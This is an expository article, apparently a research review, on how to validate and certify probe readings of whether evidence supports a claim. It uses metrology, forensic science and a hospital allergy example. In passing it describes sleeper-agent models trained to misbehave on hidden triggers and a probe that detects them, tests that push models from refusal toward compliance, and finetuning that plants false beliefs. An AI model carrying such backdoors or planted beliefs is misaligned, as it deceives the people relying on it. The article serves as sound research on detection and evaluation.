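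A measure of support doesn't always need evidence from interventions. *Case Study*, a web page that grades probing against a long list of validity criteria, compares a probe to a laboratory test that shows a drug binds to its target but not that it affects the body. It gives probing without interventions or control tasks its lowest verdict, "Proposed". That verdict is fair for claims about how the model works. But a hospital that wants to know whether the medical record supports a sentence needs a number that varies with the record, even if the model doesn't use that information. Interventions become necessary if the makers of the measure claim that the model itself treats the sentence as unsupported.

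*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) separates claims about the "vehicle", which is the activation state itself, from claims about its content, which is what the state means. The paper says it reports only the vehicle.

### Testing the instrument first

A test that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that went wrong in research on how models refuse requests. Each returned a plausible number instead of an error.

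One experiment tested whether directions involved in refusing lie within a small set of directions for moral content, by measuring how much of each direction fell inside the set. Directions known to be moral served as a positive control, a case where the right answer is already clear. At the token just before the reply in OLMo 3 7B, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions drawn to match the spread of the hidden states. A low score at that position therefore couldn't show that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

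In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping hidden states between requests changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so the method worked. A faulty method therefore doesn't explain why the same swap changed refusals erratically. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests in the test, which left little room for refusals to increase.

A test on GPT-OSS-20B had a similar problem. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that favoured compliance, none of seven refused requests changed to compliance. This didn't establish that the model couldn't be influenced, because its tendency to refuse these requests was already at its ceiling and could have weakened without reversing any refusal. With only seven requests, the result was also compatible with a true rate of change as high as about 43%. In a later test with arguments of increasing strength, 6 of 10 requests changed.

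Reblitz-Richardson recommends starting with effects known to exist, checking each intervention on a second outcome, and calculating the necessary sample size in advance. Researchers should also state whether they measured before or after the layer where the model's decision becomes fixed. One apparent difference between two models shrank from 1.03 to 0.26 when the measurement moved from layer 16 to layer 12. All of this evidence comes from one research programme with four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. The checks are still worth adopting because they take little work.

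### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three general standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible across repeated runs and on new kinds of input. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate failures.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
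|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models predict through concepts that experts have labelled, and attention methods examine how strongly a model connects different words.

These are the team's opinions, not experimental results, and the "yes" for probing seems generous. Retraining a probe on the same data may give nearly the same readings, but Lee and colleagues also want interpretations to hold on data unlike the training set. Kyriakou and colleagues' probes did much worse when moved from French to Japanese, and Klein's probes, though equally accurate, responded very differently to the same edits.

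The hospital could meet the first standard by committing to a prediction before it runs any tests. For example, it could predict that the reading for the penicillin sentence will fall below 20% if someone deletes every mention of the allergy from the record. If the reading stays at 92%, the claim is wrong.

### The tests in order

These proposals overlap enough to combine into one list. It begins with the tests whose failure would make the later ones pointless.

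1. Define the number. The makers could say that, of all sentences with a reading of 92%, pharmacists would judge the record to bear out 92%. They should also say which kinds of record this covers. If they trained the probe on whether patients really had the allergies, it estimates the chance of being correct, and "supported" is the wrong word.

2. Test it on new records. The probe should be calibrated and have a better Brier score than always giving the base rate, and the test needs difficult cases as well as easy ones.

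3. Compare it with simpler explanations. Control tasks show how much the probe could have memorised. Word counts, output probabilities and a probe on an untrained network show whether the trained model's hidden states add anything. If word counts do as well, the number may reflect only how the sentence is written.

4. Check that the next tests can detect a change. The team could add an unmistakable entry, such as a severe reaction to penicillin last month, to a record that doesn't mention allergies. If the reading doesn't move, either the probe doesn't respond to evidence or something is wrong with the test, for example because the probe reads a token that comes before the new entry. The team should also include sentences with readings near 50%, since a reading of 99% has almost no room to rise.

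5. Change the evidence and keep the sentence. The reading should fall when someone deletes the allergy entry or adds a negative skin test, and the change should match the change in the pharmacists' judgements. A probe that responds only to the familiar phrase fails here, however well calibrated it was before.

6. Change other things and keep the support. The team could replace penicillin with a rarely prescribed drug in both the record and the sentence, reword the sentence, or change the patient's name. Placebo edits show how much the reading moves for no good reason. If it falls from 92% to 60% with the rarer drug, familiarity accounts for part of the number.

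7. Take it elsewhere. The probe may fail at a hospital whose doctors write in abbreviations. The team should also check that equally accurate probes give similar readings for the same sentence.

8. Intervene on the model. This is necessary only for claims about what the model uses or believes.

If a probe passed the first four tests but failed the fifth, its makers could still report that it predicts pharmacists' judgements on this hospital's records, but they couldn't say that it measures how well a record supports a sentence. This would be clear to users if the makers listed the passed, failed and missing tests next to the number.

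### How much testing is enough

Few teams could run all of these tests on every probe. Barez and colleagues propose their own evaluation on five dimensions, from faithfulness to usefulness for people, and concede that it may require too many resources for large studies. Lin and Liu acknowledge that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate.

Probes can also be useful without full validation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. They built it from pairs of texts in which a model answers yes or no to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. An operator who wanted only an alarm could have used it without knowing how the behaviour worked.

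The best reply is that the requirements should depend on how the reading is used. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability in general. Sorting inputs into two classes, for example, requires less knowledge of a model's internal variables than editing a single fact does. In the hospital example, each row of the table adds tests to those in the rows above.

| Use | Tests to add |
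|---|---|
| Choosing which sentences a pharmacist checks first | Definition, ranking on new records, simpler explanations |
| Showing "92% supported" to a doctor | Calibration, changes to the evidence, changes to other things |
| Adding sentences to records without review | Other hospitals, other probes |
| Saying that the model itself tracks support | Interventions |

Some researchers argue that a reading counts as a measurement if it succeeds on a well-chosen practical task. Joshi and colleagues answer that such success carries over to new cases only if the task rules out explanations that would work on it but fail elsewhere. Low stakes can therefore justify skipping tests of claims that nobody makes, but they don't justify showing a number whose meaning nobody has tested. Some of the relevant checks are also easy to run. For example, Klein's method for choosing a probe that is less sensitive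 to an irrelevant property needs labels for that property but no edited texts.

A probe's use can also change. The hospital might later show doctors the output of a probe that it validated only for deciding which sentences to check first. Until the probe has passed the tests for that new use, the screen should display "check this first" or nothing, because a doctor who sees "92% supported" will reasonably assume that someone has compared the sentence with the record.

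## Reference values, error bars and official standards

Anyone can check a kitchen scale by putting a one-kilogram weight on it. Checking a measure of support similarly requires a set of claims whose support researchers already know. For the hospital's probe, the pharmacists' judgements provide that reference. Other references suit other meanings of support, and each has a weakness.

| Reference | What it can calibrate | Main weakness |
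|---|---|---|
| Graded answers | Chance of being correct | Graders make mistakes |
| Success rate over repeated answers | Chance that one model answers correctly | A confident model repeats itself, right or wrong |
| Logic and arithmetic with exact answers | Chance of being correct | No intermediate degrees of support |
| Sources with a stated reliability | Evidence in the prompt | Artificial prompts |
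| Open training data | Training exposure | Paraphrases and copies are hard to count |
| Expert grades | Evidence grade | Few grades, on differing scales |
| Invented facts added in training | Training exposure | Models may store them differently from other facts |

### Graded and repeated answers

Most studies use graded answers, and the grading errors can be large. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), one model wrote five claims about each of 20 people, and a second model compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 of the 100 as contradicted. When the researchers checked those 20 by hand, they changed 15 to supported or undecidable. They rechecked only those 20 claims, so some false claims may still have counted as supported.

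Such errors can make a calibrated probe look overconfident. Suppose 95% of the answers with a certain reading are right, and a grader misjudges one in ten right answers and one in ten wrong ones. The grader will mark only 86% as right. A hand-checked sample can show how often the grader errs, which allows a correction:

true share = (marked share − b) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With both at 0.10, the formula corrects 0.86 to 0.95. It works only if the grader errs equally often at every reading, which is doubtful if obscure claims are harder to grade.

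Success rates over repeated answers, which Li and colleagues used to train SuffiCE, have a different problem. As Keeling and Street noted, someone who is 70% sure of an answer may still give it every time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that this gives the highest accuracy. If there are two possible answers, a model that always gives the likelier one will be right 70% of the time. If it instead gives that answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, it will be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An accurate model will therefore repeat its best answer, and its success rate on a single question will be 0 or 1 however unsure it is.

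### Exact answers and stated reliability

Using mathematics problems removes the grader's errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced its training data would split its probability equally between correct and incorrect solutions, so a value of exactly 50% indicates no preference for the truth.

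This known value exposed a flaw in a common test. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability when Krestnikov counted every mistake the problem generator could make. The common test compares the correct solution only with the one mistake in the training data, and the model passed it 87.4% of the time. A model that hasn't memorized which mistake was in its training data spreads its probability over a dozen possible ones, so each one gets little. The test therefore overstated the preference for correct solutions about fourfold. When the mistakes in the main training set followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared.

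A solution is either correct or incorrect, so these tasks can't show whether a reading of 0.7 is right for a claim with moderate support. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) creates intermediate cases by telling a model how reliable a source is. A predictor that is right with probability r names one of four options. If its mistakes fall equally on the other three, the log-odds of the named option should change by

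ln(3r / (1 − r))

The change is 1.95 for a reliability of 70% and zero at the chance level of 25%. Below 25%, a model should move away from the named option. The two models tested, a Gemma and a Qwen, moved substantially towards it at 25% and even at 0%, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%. This makes the task a useful test for probes, because a reading that measured the evidence would follow the formula, while one that measured the model's own confidence would reproduce the model's errors.

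### Facts with a known history

Researchers need a more exact record of what a model has read than Ye and colleagues' counts of names to calibrate a measure of training exposure. They can get one by inventing the facts the model reads.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) did this with 50 pairs of fictional people. In all nine training runs, the more the training text favoured one of two candidate answers, the more the model preferred it. But the same exposure had an average effect about ten times as large in a Ministral model (0.531) as in a Llama model (0.054), so each model would need its own scale.

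The number of times a fact is repeated in training is a poor reference on its own, because the form of the training text matters as much as the amount. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned 20 invented facts one after another. It later answered 2.9% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when the training text repeated a single statement of each fact, and 36.8% when the text used varied examples.

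In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that supported false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and varied the number and apparent quality of these sources. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. More varied documents hardly changed its direct answers but made it much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere, such as when writing code for a smart oven.

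Rewriting the documents in *Believe It or Not* to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. That seems to conflict with *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The studies may be compatible, because the documents in *Believe It or Not* all agreed with one another, so the model did not need to decide which source to trust. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models favour the more credible source when sources in a prompt disagree, although repetition can reverse this preference. An experiment on source quality should therefore include sources that disagree and give the model a way to learn which are reliable, as the invented clinics would.

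Invented facts also have problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training a model on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues found that models abandoned claims contradicting basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, more easily under questioning, and that these claims looked different from real knowledge in the hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves traces in the hidden states, so a probe might detect the recent training instead of the support. Comparing invented facts only with one another reduces this risk.

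Replacing an invented fact doesn't erase it either. *The Future of Facts* taught models one answer, then trained them on text with a new one. The models stopped giving the old answer, but when asked to check each answer, they confirmed both.

Invented names that appear nowhere in the training data could mark the bottom of the scale. Dies and colleagues generated such names and removed any that turned up in databases or web searches. Even these names don't guarantee a reading of zero, because *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models still answer questions about people absent from their training data, though less confidently than about people who appear in it.

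### How scientists calibrated thermometers

None of these references is support itself, and checking a reading against support seems to require an instrument that already measures support. Early users of thermometers had the same problem with temperature. In a 2004 book, the philosopher Hasok Chang studied how they solved it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, reproduces the main measurements.

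According to the NYU notes, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every thermometer maker kept a private standard. Shared fixed points, such as freezing and boiling water, solved part of the problem, but thermometers that gave the same readings at 0 and 100 gave different ones in between. When mercury showed 50, alcohol showed 44 and water showed 26. Scientists could not find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

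In work published in 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated how warm each mixture should be. Where his calculation gave 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 and an alcohol thermometer read 33.7, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

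In a test published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which required no theory of heat. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another kind read 354.0°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to 340°C. Regnault therefore rejected mercury for high temperatures and kept air.

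Researchers can run Regnault's test on probes by training several on different samples and comparing their readings, much as Žliobaitė recommends. If the readings disagreed, that would show that they depend on how the probe was built. Agreement would prove less, because probes that all respond to familiarity would also agree.

The test also assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. A medical record may support a sentence to one definite degree, once someone has written down what counts as support. A claim has no single chance of being correct until someone chooses the group of answers to compare it with. Collecting more data can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a vague definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls "definitional uncertainty".

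The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of furnaces too hot for a mercury thermometer by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. According to the NYU notes, the methods his critics preferred were each as poorly established as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. A measure of support for claims about open scientific questions would be in a similar position, because nobody can check the answers yet. The best available evidence would be agreement between methods with different weaknesses, such as probes, expert forecasts and early replications.

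### Traceability and uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, now relies on documented chains of comparison. A shop's scale may depend on a test weight, which a laboratory has compared with a better weight, and so on up to a national standard. The JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organisations, defines *metrological traceability* in the international vocabulary of metrology. Its definition requires an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty.

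The chain for the hospital's probe would run from the reading to a set of marked sentences, from those to the pharmacists who marked them, and from the pharmacists to a written rule for what counts as supported. If the errors at each step are independent, their standard uncertainties combine as

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

Suppose that, for readings near 0.70, the limited number of test sentences contributes 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty, disagreement between pharmacists contributes 3, and ambiguity in the rule contributes 4. Combined in quadrature, these give 5.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 11 points either way. Even an unlimited number of test sentences would reduce that only to about 10 points, so the hospital would gain more by making the rule clearer.

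According to the JCGM, a traceable measurement can still contain mistakes or have too much uncertainty for its purpose. For example, if the hospital's rule ignored conflicting entries, its traceability chain could be complete and still lead to the wrong quantity.

### How many cases a test needs

The sampling part of the uncertainty is the easiest to calculate. To estimate a share p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

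n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a share near 70% to within 5 points, the hospital needs 323 marked sentences in that bin of readings. If only 3% of sentences get a reading near 0.70, it has to mark about 10,800 sentences to find those 323, unless it selects sentences by their reading. If it tests ten bins this way, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals misses the true value.

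A test needs more cases when the cases are related. If it includes ten sentences from each patient's record, and the results within a record have a correlation of 0.5, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, to about 1,780 sentences from 178 patients.

Showing that errors are rare requires much larger tests. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 cases. A hospital that wants to add sentences to records without review, and to state with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand is wrong, therefore needs to check about 3,000 sentences and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 4,740 sentences in total.

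Many studies of confidence fall far short of this. Each model made only eight or nine errors in the main tests of *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, so the paper doesn't claim to show that any two methods perform equally well.

### Likelihood ratios in forensic science

Forensic science has the most developed practice for reporting the strength of evidence as a number. An expert who compares a recorded voice with a suspect's doesn't report the probability that the suspect is the speaker, because that also depends on the other evidence in the case. The expert reports a likelihood ratio:

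LR = P(similarity, if the suspect is the speaker) / P(similarity, if someone else is)

The likelihood ratio of a probe's reading is how often supported claims get that reading divided by how often unsupported claims do. The logarithm of this ratio is Good's weight of evidence. In the earlier example, the company's probe gave its high reading to 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that reading has a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, so users who saw it on a certificate could multiply the odds from their own base rate by 3, as long as the 90% and 30% still held.

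To validate a method, forensic scientists apply it to recordings whose speakers they know, made under conditions like those of real cases. In a 2017 guideline, Meuwly, Ramos and Haraksim recommend setting pass marks in advance for accuracy, discrimination, calibration and robustness, among other properties. A common measure of accuracy is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which Brümmer and du Preez introduced in 2006 for speaker recognition:

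Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over true cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over false cases]

For a probe, true cases are supported claims and false cases are unsupported ones. The cost is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a method that always reports an LR of 1, which favors neither side. It becomes very large when a method reports strong evidence for the wrong side.

| What the company's probe reports | LR, high reading | LR, low reading | Cllr |
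|---|---|---|---|
| Correct strength | 3 | 1/7 | 0.70 |
| Ten times too strong | 30 | 1/70 | 1.08 |

Both versions rank the answers identically, but the exaggerated one is worse than no report. Forensic scientists separate poor calibration from limited discrimination by rescaling the ratios as well as possible and recalculating the cost. Here the cost falls from 1.08 to 0.70, so poor calibration accounts for 0.38 of the original cost and limited discrimination for the other 0.70.

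The number of test cases also limits how large a likelihood ratio the data can justify. Suppose none of 300 unsupported sentences gets a reading above 0.95, while 90% of supported ones do. The true share of unsupported sentences with readings above 0.95 could still be as high as 1%, so the data justify a ratio of only about 90.

Forensic scientists can record speakers whose identity is certain. The hospital has only its pharmacists' opinions, so it would have to include their disagreements in the uncertainty.

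### Official standards

Official documents on AI give general guidance on evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023. It recommends assessing performance with measures of uncertainty and formally reporting the results, but it does not prescribe methods. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published a technical specification on assessing classifiers in 2022 and a standard for managing AI systems in 2023. A probe is a classifier, so the specification's performance measures could apply to it.

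The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. Providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. The Act also directs the European Commission to work with metrology bodies to encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) comes closest to covering internal readings, because it lists a model's activations, or hidden states, among the things evaluators may need access to. Neither document explains how to validate or report a reading from hidden states.

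Metrologists have only begun to work on AI. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a workshop on AI and uncertainty in November 2025. The workshop's main conclusions were that the two fields need shared terms, that metrology's principles could help assure the quality of AI results, and that uncertainty matters when AI systems classify things.

The committee also decided in January 2026 to put a new edition of its vocabulary to a six-month vote. The draft covers nominal properties in more detail. These are categories without a size, such as blood group. This could help with labels such as "supported" or "unsupported", for which an error bar of "plus or minus 5" makes no sense. The committee's working groups couldn't agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, so the draft keeps the old one.

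### What a certificate should contain

*Fundamental concepts of metrology* (Mari, 2025) argues that a measurement differs from an opinion in having a public and transparent statement of its reliability, not in being true or of good quality. A certificate for a support reading would be such a statement. The table uses invented figures to show what a certificate for the hospital's probe might contain.

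| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of sentences that pharmacists judge the record to support, under a published rule |
| Valid range | English-language records from this hospital, sentences about drug allergies |
| Instrument | Digital fingerprints of the model and probe, layer, token position, serving software |
| Reference | 12,000 sentences, two pharmacists each, marked in March 2026 |
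| Calibration | Readings near 0.70: 70% supported, ± 11 points |
| Discrimination | AUROC 0.86, Cllr 0.62 |
| Changed evidence | Average fall of 0.71 when the only allergy entry is deleted |
| Irrelevant changes | Average fall of 0.06 when a rare drug replaces a common one |
| Failed or missing tests | No test at other hospitals, no interventions |
| Expiry | Any change of model, or March 2027 |

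Discrimination needs its own line because well-calibrated confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence. The distributions it used imply an AUROC of about 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions would also reduce right answers from 75% to about 35%.

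The fingerprints matter because a model's name doesn't identify a fixed instrument. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked the same named model to rank solutions, sending identical requests on consecutive days. The rankings had an agreement score of 0.78, far below the 0.99 they had required in advance. Four providers had similar problems, and running a model on their own server helped only when the server wasn't busy. Many of the solutions were nearly tied, which made stable rankings unusually hard, and the study didn't examine hidden states. But the way a server groups requests can slightly change the model's calculations, so a certificate should also report how much a reading varies across repeats of the same request.

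An outside group should look for weaknesses in the certificate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for structured arguments that an AI system is safe, because developers have blind spots about their own work. The paper also calculates that an argument with seven independent parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. A certificate depends on a similar chain of steps, so one weak step can undermine it.

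Anyone with suitable test records can repeat the whole procedure on an open model. Most of the tests need only sentences and readings, so outsiders could also run them on a closed model if its developer offered an interface that returns the reading for any text. An independent laboratory could then submit records the developer has never seen, delete allergy entries, swap drug names and calculate the calibration itself.

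Such an interface wouldn't prove that the readings come from the certified model and probe, or show what the model uses them for. To check either, an auditor would need supervised access to the weights, for example on the developer's computers. The auditor could then confirm the fingerprints, rerun a sample of the tests and try interventions without taking a copy of the model.

The hospital could also avoid the problem by using an open model to judge the closed model's text, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with their observer models. Anyone with suitable records could then check every line of the certificate. However, the certificate would describe how well the record supports a sentence, not what the closed model's hidden states contain.
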